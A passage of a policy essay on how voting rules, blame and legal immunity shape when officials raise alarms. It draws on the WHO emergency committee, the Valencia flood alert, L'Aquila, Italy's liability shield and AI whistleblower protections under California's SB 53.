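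Members may also vote strategically. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, pointed out that a juror's vote matters only when it is decisive, so a rational juror should ask what must be true in that case. In the committee of five, a member whose vote is decisive under unanimity knows that the other four all want to escalate. The danger is then about 97% likely even if this member saw nothing, so the member should vote yes. If one vote is enough to escalate, a member's vote is decisive only when the other four saw nothing, so the member should vote no even after seeing a sign of danger. Strategic voting therefore partly offsets the chosen rule, with unanimity producing more alarms than the table suggests and the one-vote rule producing fewer.

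Fear of blame is a different motive and can make a one-vote rule fail more badly. The committee members may all agree that someone should raise the alarm, but each may want someone else to do it.

### Few votes to start, more to continue

A committee can use different rules for starting a step and for prolonging it. Suppose two members can order a restriction for one day, and it then lapses unless three vote to continue it. Better evidence arrives overnight, so each member now recognises real danger 90% of the time and is wrongly alarmed 5% of the time. If the new judgments are independent of the old ones, the committee both starts and continues the restriction in 91% of real dangers and in about one in 10,000 cases where there is no danger. It still orders a needless one-day restriction in 8% of cases without danger.

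Several constitutions require the legislature to approve any extension of emergency powers. Spain's government can declare a state of alarm for up to 15 days, but only the Congress of Deputies can authorise an extension. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it by a majority, and each later extension needs 60%. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed going further by requiring a simple majority to keep emergency powers in force for the first two months, then 60%, 70% and eventually 80%.

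A high bar for renewal can end a justified response too soon, particularly if a successful first step has made the danger less visible. Legislatures can also weaken the rule, as Spain's Congress did in October 2020 when it extended a pandemic state of alarm by six months in a single vote. The Constitutional Court ruled a year later that the extension was unconstitutional. The arrangement also suits only steps that people can undo, and the effects of a warning can't be quickly reversed once a city has started to evacuate.

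Committees also need to know what happens if they can't agree. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff have to pause the activity if they fail to establish that an alert is false, so a deadlock leads to escalation. In most committees, a deadlock leads to no action, so a member who opposes an alarm can block it by prolonging the discussion.

### The WHO's Emergency Committee

The WHO's committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, to discuss a new coronavirus in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Its members split almost evenly on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. Opponents thought it was too early to declare one because there were few cases abroad, and some disliked having to choose between a full emergency and none. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one. When the committee met again on January 30, confirmed cases in China alone had risen from fewer than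 600 to more than 7,700. The members agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and he declared it one that day.

A rule requiring two votes in five would have led to an emergency declaration a week earlier. The effect of that week's delay is less clear. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, concluded that the WHO could have made the declaration at the first meeting. The panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments kept waiting after the declaration.

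The members who disliked the all-or-nothing choice had a point, since an intermediate level would have been easier to support on weak evidence. But when countries amended the rules in 2024, they added a level above the existing emergency rather than below it.

Tedros faced another divided committee in July 2022, when nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six favoured it. He declared one on July 23, when countries had reported more than 16,000 cases. No Director-General had declared an emergency without the committee's backing before. Six out of fifteen is two in five, so he in effect applied the rule that does best in the table, though he did not describe it that way.

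The WHO's Director-General could declare the emergency against the majority of his expert committee because the committee only advises. A body with the power to refuse consent would have stopped him. But he risked more blame than if he had waited. The WHO published the arguments on both sides, so if the declaration had proved needless, critics could have quoted his own experts against him. Criticism of the WHO's slowness in 2020 may have lowered his threshold by making him more afraid of missing a warning, but that is a guess about his motives.

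Another way to protect committee members is to hide their names. The WHO did this during the 2009 influenza pandemic, saying it wanted to shield them from outside pressure. When the pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger under the influence of drug companies. Secrecy made the accusation harder to answer, so the WHO took the blame instead of the members.

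### The Valencia flood alert

On October 29, 2024, floods in eastern Spain killed 230 people. Oelofse (2026), in *Court rejects move to indict Valencia leader over floods*, calls them the country's deadliest natural disaster in decades. The national weather agency, Aemet, had issued a red alert before 8 a.m. Valencia's regional government sent a phone warning at 8:11 p.m., hours after people had started dying.

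In between, the decision was in the hands of the Cecopi, an emergency coordination centre that brings together regional politicians, technical staff, the fire service and national agencies. Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister for justice and the interior, led it. It began meeting at 5 p.m. According to ARA's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*, from a Catalan newspaper, the emergency line received 2,438 calls in the next hour. ("Dana" is the Spanish term for the type of storm that caused the floods.)

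ARA's *A senior Emergency Services official claims that Salomé Pradas and the Fire* (2025) reports the testimony that Jorge Suárez, the deputy director general of emergencies, gave to the investigating judge. Suárez said he proposed a phone alert at 5:15 and again at 5:38. By 5:45 he had drafted a message in a notebook, telling people to move to higher floors. José Miguel Basset, the head of the provincial fire service, feared it would cause panic and make people flee their towns, and wanted experts to review the text. At 6:00 Salomé Pradas suspended the video meeting that national agencies had joined and continued for an hour with only the people in the building.

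A technician had the message ready at 6:38. Suárez testified that Pradas and two other senior officials then halted it because they thought they should notify the mayors first. Pradas also doubted whether she had the legal power to confine people to their homes, and she wanted a request to suspend travel softened to "please avoid." She and the president of the provincial council also asked for changes to the Valencian spelling and vocabulary.

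Pradas also faced pressure from outside the room, in messages that a deputy later read out in Spain's Congress of Deputies. At 7:54 p.m. the sender asked her to stay calm and not to confine anyone, and a minute later called confining a whole province "una barbaridad" (an outrage).

On Suárez's account, anyone with an objection could hold up the message, so the Cecopi worked much like a committee that needs unanimity. Someone who accepted that the danger was real could still cause a delay by thinking that something about the message needed fixing. A calculation based on yes-or-no votes does not account for this weakness. A text approved in advance would have prevented most of the arguments. ARA's *Who's who at Cecopio* quotes Pradas as saying that the alert system was still being tested and that the technicians had no guidelines on what to write.

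The group was also bad at sharing what its members knew. At 6:43 the river authority sent an email about the extraordinary flow in the Poio ravine, whose flooding caused the vast majority of the deaths. The head of the emergency service's analysis unit testified that nobody forwarded it to the Cecopi because five people from the river authority were at the meeting. But Pradas had cut the video link at 6:00, and the officials in the building did not learn about the ravine until after 7.

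It is uncertain how many lives an earlier message would have saved. The early drafts concerned the feared collapse of a dam on another river, the Magro, and might not have reached the people near the Poio. The message that finally went out told people to avoid travel but didn't advise them to go upstairs. A second message at 8:57 added that advice. Suárez also had reasons to stress his own promptness. Pradas denies that her requests delayed anything, and says she first saw a draft shortly before 7.

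Afterwards, the participants disagreed about who had been in charge. Pradas said the technicians had made all the decisions and she could only listen and coordinate. But one of those technicians testified, according to ARA's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*, that Pradas had told staff to send nothing until she authorised it. Regional politicians also blamed the river authority and Aemet for poor warnings, and the national government's delegate complained that the suspensions had left national officials unable to do anything. Committee members who expect to be able to argue like this later can each expect to bear only a fraction of M.

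### The criminal case and the next red alert

The committee spread the blame, but the courts have focused it on individuals. Judge Nuria Ruiz Tobarra is investigating possible negligent homicide and injury, and Orain's *Negligence in DANA management?* names two suspects, Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso. Pradas told the judge that she lacked experience and had left matters to the technicians. Argüeso said he had not known what was happening.

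The judge also wanted to investigate Carlos Mazón, the regional president, who resigned in November 2025, but Valencia's High Court refused in March 2026. ARA's *The Valencian High Court rejects indicting Mazón* explains that regional law gives sole command of an emergency to the minister in charge, so Mazón had no specific legal duty to act. He would have had one only if he had declared a catastrophic emergency, which he never did. The court has since dismissed the appeals, according to ARA's *The Valencian High Court of Justice confirms its refusal to indict Mazón*.

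That rule gives a president who fears prosecution a reason not to escalate. Declaring the higher level moves the legal duty, and the risk of being charged with failing in it, from a subordinate to the president.

Two years after the flood, neither suspect has stood trial. In September 2026 the judge extended the investigation by six months, citing the case's "extreme gravity" (El Plural, *La jueza de la DANA prorroga seis meses más la instrucción*, 2026). By late October the case file filled 71 volumes and included 690 statements, and several lawyers doubted the investigation would close before April 2027 (Pellicer Terol, *La macrocausa por la DANA en Valencia alcanza 71 tomos*, 2026). The judge sees clear indications that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented deaths in La Torre, an outlying district of the city of Valencia (RTVE, *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"*, 2026). In her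 latest order, according to *La investigació judicial de la dana continua apuntant a la gestió* (2026), published by Crònica Camp de Túria, she says that officials should have watched the ravines constantly, with all available staff, even from the day before. Mazón has joined the proceedings as a sort of "potential suspect," in Marco's words (*Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat*, 2026).

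During another red alert on September 28, 2025, Valencia's emergency officials sent the phone warning at 3:28 p.m., shortly after Aemet's announcement and before the storm arrived. In 2024 the same step took more than twelve hours. The judge asked for a report on the new alert, according to ARA's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment*.

The officials who sent the alert had seen two of their predecessors become criminal suspects for acting late, so M had risen sharply. F had probably fallen too, since few people in Valencia would have complained about an unnecessary message eleven months after the flood. The officials had also used the system before. One fast alert is too little evidence to separate these causes, but any of them could have sped up the warning without any change in the committee's members or how it reached decisions.

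## Legal protection for officials who act in good faith

Valencia's courts have made waiting riskier for future officials by investigating two of those who waited on the day of the flood. A legislature can also make acting safer by protecting officials who raise an alarm in good faith. Whether such protection leads to earlier alarms depends on whether the law previously punished officials for raising an alarm unnecessarily or for raising it too late.

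### Immunity, indemnity and safe harbor

An immunity is a legal rule that bars a claim or prosecution against a person for an act or omission. Absolute immunity applies regardless of the person's motives. In *State Liability*, an economic analysis of claims against public bodies, De Mot and Faure give the example of American judges, who cannot be sued for mistakes in applying the law. They argue that without this immunity, a judge unsure about a case might rule against whichever party was less likely to sue.

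Good-faith immunity, often called qualified immunity, does not cover bad faith or, usually, serious carelessness. In Belgium, civil servants are personally liable only for intentional fault, gross negligence or repeated minor negligence. Many American states protect firefighters from claims over mistakes at a fire unless the firefighters were grossly negligent or worse.

An indemnity is a promise by the state to pay the damages, and usually the legal costs, if someone sues an official and wins. This protects the official's savings but not their reputation, and they may still spend years answering questions about a single decision.

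A safe harbor protects only people who meet stated conditions, such as recording their evidence or limiting how long an order lasts. Courts can often check such conditions more easily than they can find out what an official believed.

Courts test good faith either subjectively, by asking whether the official honestly believed the action was proper, or objectively, by asking whether a reasonable official could have believed it. In 1982 the US Supreme Court dropped the subjective test for most constitutional claims against officials, because courts could seldom settle arguments about motive without a trial. Officials are now immune from damages unless they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known about.

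Officials protected by a good-faith rule can still face years of litigation over their state of mind. English law largely protects bank supervisors from lawsuits over their regulatory work unless they acted in bad faith. After the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991, its liquidators therefore had to allege that Bank of England officials had acted dishonestly. They sued in 1993, the trial began in 2004, and they abandoned the case in November 2005. The Bank won, but its officials had been under accusation for twelve years.

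### Why equal protection leaves the threshold unchanged

The official in the worked example loses 4 units from a false alarm (F) and 6 from a missed warning (M), and escalates when the probability of danger is above 40%. The table shows how different kinds of protection would change that threshold.

| Protection | F | M | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Halves the blame for both mistakes | 2 | 3 | 40% |
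| Halves the blame for false alarms only | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Halves the blame for missed warnings only | 4 | 3 | 57% |

The official escalates when the odds of danger, p/(1 − p), exceed F/M, where F is the official's penalty for a false alarm and M is the penalty for a missed emergency. A law that multiplies F by a and M by b changes this threshold to (a/b) × (F/M). If a and b are equal, the threshold stays the same, however much protection the law gives.

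Equal protection can still save time, because officials often have a third option: asking lawyers or another department for an opinion that shields them from blame. Suppose asking leaves the official with 1.5 units of blame. Without legal protection, the expected blame is 4(1 − p) for escalating and 6p for holding back, where p is the probability of danger. Both exceed 1.5 when p is between 25% and 62.5%, so the official asks for an opinion in that range. If the law halves both kinds of blame, at least one choice always carries less than 1.5 units, and the official decides without asking. But the official still holds back until the probability reaches 40%.

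Legal protection lowers the threshold only if it covers officials who raise an alarm more fully than those who stay silent. In the example, halving F alone brings the threshold to 25%. That is still far above society's threshold of 2% for a brief restriction, so this degree of favouritism would not make reckless alarms attractive. Legal protection could halve F only if legal liability made up at least half of it.

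### Italy's shield for officials who act

For more than five years, Italy gave officials more legal protection for acting, including raising an alarm, than for failing to act. Italian officials who cause the state a financial loss through intent or gross negligence may have to repay it, and a special audit court, the Corte dei conti, hears the cases. In July 2020 the government suspended liability for gross negligence when an official's action caused the loss, but kept it when the loss came from a failure to act. The government wanted to restart the economy after the pandemic closures, and it wrote in its explanatory report that officials should run a greater risk by doing nothing than by acting.

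The audit court's branch in Campania challenged the rule, but Italy's Constitutional Court upheld it as a temporary measure in *Sentenza 132/2024* (2024). The court reasoned that any liability rule risks deterring officials either too much or too little, so a legislature has to decide which danger is worse in the circumstances. The court would not accept a permanent version, because the public would then bear almost all the losses and grossly careless officials would have little to fear.

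Italy's parliament let the liability shield run until the end of 2025 and then replaced it. The Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* (2026) restores liability for gross negligence, defines it to include a manifest breach of the applicable law, and caps the damages. Critics quoted in L'Indipendente's *Corte dei Conti, la riforma è legge* (2025) think the law reduces officials' responsibility unreasonably. It is hard to tell whether the original shield made officials act faster, because the decree that created it also simplified public procurement, and Italy soon began receiving European recovery money with deadlines attached.

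### Is it fair to protect alarms more than silence?

Suppose two officials weigh similar evidence with equal care. One escalates, the other waits, and both turn out to be wrong. A law that protects only the first seems to punish the second for guessing differently.

The Constitutional Court considered a related objection that the shield favoured officials in management roles over those who supervise them. It answered that officials in both groups can act or fail to act, and that the shield treated the acts of both groups alike. That answers the objection, but it does not explain why acts should have more protection than omissions.

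There are better reasons to give extra protection to officials who raise alarms. In the example of a brief restriction, a needless order does 1 unit of harm to society, while failing to issue a needed one does 49. Extra protection also partly makes up for the greater exposure of the official who signs an order. Officials who wait can keep the ordinary good-faith protection, under which a careful decision to wait on weak evidence brings no liability even if a disaster follows.

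People harmed by a false alarm have a stronger complaint, because immunity may leave them with nobody to sue. The state can compensate them without making the official pay. However, De Mot and Faure warn that a public body that has to pay damages may tell its staff to protect it, for example by refusing any permit that carries the slightest risk. An agency that had to compensate AI companies might tell its staff not to halt a system until they were certain. Paying compensation from a fund outside the agency's budget would avoid this.

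### US federal officials already have protection

Under the Westfall Act of 1988, people harmed by a federal employee's negligence at work ordinarily have to sue the United States instead of the employee. The Attorney General certifies that the employee was doing their job, and the government becomes the defendant. The act does not cover claims that an official violated the Constitution, but officials have good-faith immunity against them, and the Supreme Court has become very reluctant to allow new kinds of constitutional claims.

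The government also has its own defence, the discretionary-function exception, which bars claims over decisions that involve judgment about public policy. It covers both acts and failures to act, even if the official abused the discretion. Someone harmed by a federal decision may therefore be unable to hold either the official or the government liable.

The exception does not apply where officials had no choice to make. De Mot and Faure describe a case in which a federal agency had allegedly licensed a polio vaccine without first receiving legally required test data. A mandatory trigger could remove the exception in the same way. If a regulation required the Commerce Secretary to halt an AI model under a stated condition and the Secretary did not, victims would have a better chance of suing the United States. The Secretary would still be personally protected, so any added pressure would come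 from the department.

When Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June 2026, he had little reason to fear a damages award. He had more reason to worry about his reputation, losing the president's confidence, or a judge overturning the order. A new statutory immunity for officials who halt AI systems might therefore change very little.

State officials depend mostly on state law for protection, and the Westfall Act does not protect anyone from prosecution. Michigan prosecutors charged the state's former health director, Nick Lyon, with involuntary manslaughter over deaths from Legionnaires' disease during the Flint water crisis, accusing him of failing to warn the public in time. The case failed on procedural grounds after a 2022 ruling by the state's supreme court. Such cases could influence the California officials who receive AI developers' incident reports.

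### France, China and the bank supervisors

French mayors who had to reopen schools in May 2020 feared prosecution if someone caught COVID-19 there. A law of May 11 required criminal courts to consider a person's powers and resources in the crisis, and the nature of their duties, before convicting them of an unintentional offence. The Senate had wanted to exclude most liability for ordinary carelessness. The Constitutional Council found that the final text was no different from the general law.

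The French rule is a poor model for encouraging alarms. Prosecutors bring charges of manslaughter or endangerment mainly against people who did too little to protect others, so leniency in such cases lowers M more than F. If it lowered M from 6 to 5 and left F at 4, the threshold would rise from 40% to 44%. A higher threshold may have suited the government, which was trying to reopen schools.

China's "fault tolerance" rules cover officials' careers, which Western immunities usually do not. In 2018 the Communist Party's leadership told party and state bodies to be lenient with officials who make honest mistakes while attempting reform. Reviewers are supposed to consider the official's motives, the procedure followed, the consequences and any effort to repair the damage. This could reduce a part of F that no court controls, but the official depends on the goodwill of superiors who might want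 someone to blame. The policy also concerns experiments in reform more than warnings of danger. It did not give local leaders the authority to speak in January 2020, when Wuhan's mayor said on television that he had needed permission from above to release information about the new coronavirus.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together central banks and regulators, sets international standards for bank supervision. Its core principles call for laws that protect supervisors and their staff against lawsuits over good-faith actions and omissions, and against the cost of defending themselves. This protects action and inaction almost equally, so it should not by itself make supervisors act sooner.

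American experience fits that prediction. Supervisors were slow to intervene at Silicon Valley Bank even though they were largely safe from damages claims, so fear of paying damages cannot explain much of the delay.

### L'Aquila and a night in Garfagnana

In April 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila after months of smaller tremors. A week earlier, a government commission had met there to assess the danger. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

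Many people took this as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. Alexander (2014), in *Communicating earthquake risk to the public*, calls the trial one of the most misunderstood developments of its time in disaster risk reduction. According to the science magazine Eos, prosecutors accused the seven of contributing to 29 deaths by assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring residents. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* adds that prosecutors believed De Bernardinis's reassurances had persuaded people to sleep indoors that night.

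An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but reduced his sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014) reports that the court also cleared him over 16 of the 29 deaths. Italy's highest criminal court upheld both outcomes a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

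De Bernardinis got into trouble for telling the public not to worry. A law that protects all acts more than omissions would favour an official who gives such reassurance over one who says nothing, so a law meant to encourage alarms has to protect escalation specifically. Italy's 2020 shield would not have helped De Bernardinis in a criminal court, because it covered only the state's financial losses.

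By January 31, 2013, three months after the convictions, people in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany had been feeling tremors for a week. According to a timeline on the local news site barganews, the Civil Protection Department told the mayor of Castelnuovo di Garfagnana at 9 p.m. that day that strong tremors were possible, and he sent a tweet at 10:19. Other towns followed, and thousands of people were advised to sleep in cars or in schools used as shelters. Staff evacuated hospitals and care homes. No large earthquake came, and everyone went home the next day.

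The BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013) quotes Franco Gabrielli, the head of Civil Protection, calling the alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence." His spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, said that scientists who put a risk between zero and 40% would now report 40%, even if they believed it was closer to zero. She blamed the trial itself more than the verdict. If she was right, an indemnity would have done little to reassure the scientists, because it covers their costs but does not prevent a trial.

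Her account suggests that liability can distort the evidence as well as the decision. A mayor who always hears the highest figure in the range cannot tell a serious warning from a defensive one. Setting the right alarm threshold does not help if the reported probability is wrong.

The convictions may not have caused the Garfagnana alarm. Gabrielli ran the department whose former deputy head was among those convicted, so he was hardly neutral about the trial. Stefano Gresta, the head of the national geophysics institute, thought that poor communication between levels of government had contributed to the alarm. People in Garfagnana had also left their homes after a televised earthquake alert in January 1985, long before the trial. No earthquake followed that alert either, and critics accused Civil Protection of raising a false alarm, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto Garfagnana, tweet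 Comune uscite di casa, scossa non arriva* (2013). The deaths in L'Aquila could also have frightened officials without any prosecution.

Even if the alarm was defensive, it may not have been reckless. Spending a night in a car is a minor hardship compared with being inside a house when it collapses, and one resident told the BBC that the people who left their homes did not really mind. Moving hospital patients in January is more dangerous and would need stronger evidence.

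### Doctors whose patients could not sue

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) estimates how doctors behave when a patient has no right to sue. Active-duty American soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their family members could. Both groups could sue over treatment in civilian hospitals. The paper bases its estimate on these differences.

Soldiers may differ from their families in health, and patients who choose a military hospital may differ from those who choose a civilian one. Frakes and Gruber therefore also used hospital closures on military bases. A closure moves patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their illnesses, and only the soldiers gain a right to sue. If spending on soldiers then rises more than spending on family members, liability is a likely reason.

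Researchers found that doctors' immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, but they call the evidence suggestive. The estimate also covers only one part of medicine, though NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* reports that the whole military health system costs $50 billion a year.

For alarms, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. Patients seldom sue over an unnecessary test but may well sue over a missed illness. Liability therefore mainly increases a doctor's M, so doctors order tests and treatment at a lower probability of disease. Immunity removed that pressure, and the doctors provided less care.

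Immunity could also raise the warning threshold for officials who mainly fear prosecution or lawsuits for failing to warn. Suppose the law accounts for 1 of an official's 4 units of F and 3 of the 6 units of M. Complete immunity would reduce both to 3, raising the threshold from 40% to 50%. In L'Aquila and Valencia, where the courts pursued people for saying too little or too late, a general immunity would probably have made officials slower to warn.

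### Does liability make public bodies timid?

De Mot and Faure explain that an unclear legal standard encourages excessive caution because taking too little precaution can cost a person far more than taking too much. In their example, someone can buy up to five units of precaution at €100 each. Four units are best for society, because a fifth would prevent only €50 in expected accident losses. If a court mistakenly requires only three units, a person who knows this saves €100 by not buying the fourth. But if the court requires five, a person who bought four is liable for the remaining €2,300 in expected losses. Including the €400 spent on precaution, that person faces an expected total of €2,700, compared with €500 for someone who bought all five units.

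A safety inspector is more tempted to demand excessive precautions than a private person is to take them, because the inspected company pays for what the inspector demands. In *Discretion and the Economics of Defensive Behaviour by Public Bodies*, De Mot and Faure (2016) conclude that officials need some immunity where the right decision is uncertain, but not for bad faith, gross negligence or breaking a clear rule. They find that French and German law largely follows this pattern, and English law does so to a lesser extent.

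In an AI emergency, the cautious choice is less obvious, because the company might sue if the official halts its system and victims might sue over a missed warning if the official waits. De Mot and Faure expect liability to make bank supervisors too strict, because it is hard to prove afterwards that a supervisor was stricter than necessary. An AI company with good lawyers and detailed sales figures might prove its losses more easily than the victims of a diffuse harm could, which would push officials toward leniency.

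*Public Authority Liability and the Chilling Effect* (De Mot and Faure, 2014) reports that some studies find that liability makes officials defensive and others do not. *Is "Defensive Practice" Defensible?* (Norton, 2018) describes an opposing view among lawyers, that the threat of paying damages makes public bodies more careful in a beneficial way.

Battini and Decarolis (2019), in *L'amministrazione si difende*, later found a small effect in Italy. They studied the gap between the end of design and the start of the tender in 16,537 public works projects, a period when officials can easily stall by requesting opinions they do not need. The gap was on average three times as long as planned, and each additional judgment by the regional audit court increased the overrun by about 1%. Because a busy year for construction could produce both more judgments and longer delays, they used changes in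 the courts' staffing, which affect the number of judgments but should not otherwise affect the projects.

One example is a flood protection project in Genoa, where a losing bidder challenged the contract for works to stop the Bisagno torrent from overflowing. The court expressly let the works continue, but the special commissioner in charge waited about three years for the final judgment because he could have been personally liable if the court later found that the contract had gone to the wrong firm. The law exposed him to much more liability for acting than for waiting, so protection that covered acts but not failures to act would have addressed the problem directly.

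Surveys suggest that officials are more defensive than they need to be, though not only because of lawsuits. Battini and Decarolis cite a study in which 950 managers in a German public administration said that about a quarter of their most important decisions in the previous year had been defensive. Italian procurement officials surveyed in Decarolis (2020), *Indagine sull'amministrazione difensiva*, put the share at 30% to 50%, but only 10% to 20% chose the defensive option when given specific situations. Officials may overestimate how often fear drives their decisions, or they may be more willing to take risks in a questionnaire than at work.

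### What immunity does not cover

In 2009 France's health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine against a new strain of influenza. The pandemic was mild, fewer than one in ten French people were vaccinated, and critics ridiculed her for years over the waste. No legal immunity could have protected her from that ridicule. Some commentators changed their minds about her in 2020, when France ran short of masks, but an official deciding whether to raise an alarm can't count on being vindicated by a later disaster.

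Immunity can also protect careless officials. The Italian shield reached the Constitutional Court through a case about a military police cashier accused of stealing more than €2 million with 78 unauthorised cheques. Prosecutors said that other officers had added the required second signature on trust. Nine of the cheques dated from after July 2020, so the shield would protect an officer who had carelessly signed them, but not one who had merely failed to check the accounts.

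Lawsuits also bring out information. De Mot and Faure count this among the advantages of holding public bodies liable, although they consider litigation an expensive way to get information. If an official who halts an AI system is immune, nobody may ever have to explain the decision under oath.

### Conditions for an AI emergency

A safe harbor could guard against these dangers while protecting officials who halt or restrict an AI system. It would cover the decision to escalate, leaving officials who publicly reassured people or decided to wait with only the ordinary good-faith protection.

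To qualify for protection, an official should have to state, when giving the order, the evidence for it, the harm it is meant to prevent, and why a milder step would not be enough. In an emergency, one page would be sufficient. The official could withhold sensitive details from the public but not from the reviewers. The statement should only have to show that the danger was likely enough to justify that step, because requiring proof of harm would defeat the purpose.

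The protection should also have a time limit. It might cover the first 72 hours of a restriction and continue only if the official renews the order with an updated account of the evidence. This would let officials act early on weak information without giving them a reason to leave a mistaken order in place.

An independent body should review every protected order within a few weeks, including those that seemed to go well. It would need access to secret evidence and to the company's data. Officials should keep the protection even if the danger turns out not to have been real, but lose it if they lied about the evidence, acted for personal or political gain, or issued an order that no reasonable person could have thought justified.

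The conditions for protection need to be simple enough for officials to know in advance whether they qualify. Suppose full protection would lower F from 4 to 2, with M still at 6, but an official thinks the chance of qualifying is only 50%. The expected F is then 3, and the threshold falls to 33% instead of 25%.

The June 12 order would have failed at least two of these conditions, because it had no end date and nothing required an independent review. Lutnick could have set an end date by adding a sentence to his letter. Requiring an independent review would have taken action by Congress or the White House to set up a reviewing body before the emergency.

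## Protection for those who report danger, and the problem of too many alarms

Legal protection helps officials act early only if somebody reports the danger early. In June 2026 the warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, a large company with its own researchers. More often, employees of the company that built the model will notice a danger first, and they can lose their jobs for reporting it.

### Employees who report their own company

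An official who raises a correct alarm usually escapes blame, but a company may punish an employee for a report whether or not the danger is real. Suppose an employee loses 9 units by reporting in either case, and 6 by staying silent about a real danger. If the probability of danger is p, the expected loss from silence is 6p. This is at most 6, so the employee keeps quiet even when certain of the danger. If legal protection reduces the loss from reporting to 3, the employee will report once the probability of danger passes 50%. If it reduces the loss to 0.6, the threshold falls to 10%.

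*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives an example of these costs. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

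California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that developers may not use rules or contracts to stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals such a risk or violation, so a reasonable report stays protected even if the danger turns out not to exist. The employee may go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, but the list does not include journalists.

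The law protects some employees more than others. Any employee can safely report a violation of SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That would include a company ignoring its own published safety framework. But only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can rely on SB 53 when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. An engineer in another department who discovered the same danger would also have to identify a violation to be protected.

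The bill lost its protection for contractors as it moved through the legislature, according to a California Assembly analysis. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* adds that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

Safety staff still have to judge whether what they have seen is serious enough to qualify for protection. The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must arise from a risk of harm large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic. Early evidence seldom shows how many people could be killed or injured. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch think the protections fall short as written, but that the state could fix much of the problem by interpreting them generously.

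The standard is lower for reports made inside the company. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to give safety staff a way to report anonymously, and an honest belief in the danger is enough to use it. The difference is sensible, since a mistaken internal report wastes a few colleagues' time, while a mistaken report to the attorney general could start an investigation.

Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is enough to keep other employees quiet. SB 53 makes such cases easier for employees to win. Once they show that a protected report contributed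 to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

Federal law has no equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 that would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of a substantial and specific danger even if nobody had broken a law. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals before it.

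### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Whistleblower laws protect people who report others, and because of a 1974 crash, American aviation also protects people who report themselves. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

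The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details from the reports. They date-stamp the part of the form that identifies the pilot, return it to the pilot, and keep no copy.

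If the FAA later discovers the mistake by another route, the stamped slip protects the pilot from a fine or a suspended licence, though the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule. The pilot must have sent the report within ten days and must have had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows the pilot is not competent to fly. Airlines run similar programmes with their own exclusions, including drug or alcohol use and intentional falsification.

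A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore benefits from reporting it, and NASA has received roughly two million reports. Many describe minor slips that pilots reported mainly to protect themselves. These reports do little harm, because no one has to ground an aircraft when one arrives. Analysts read them, look for patterns and send out an alert if they find a hazard. Nobody can say how many crashes the program has prevented, since flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons.

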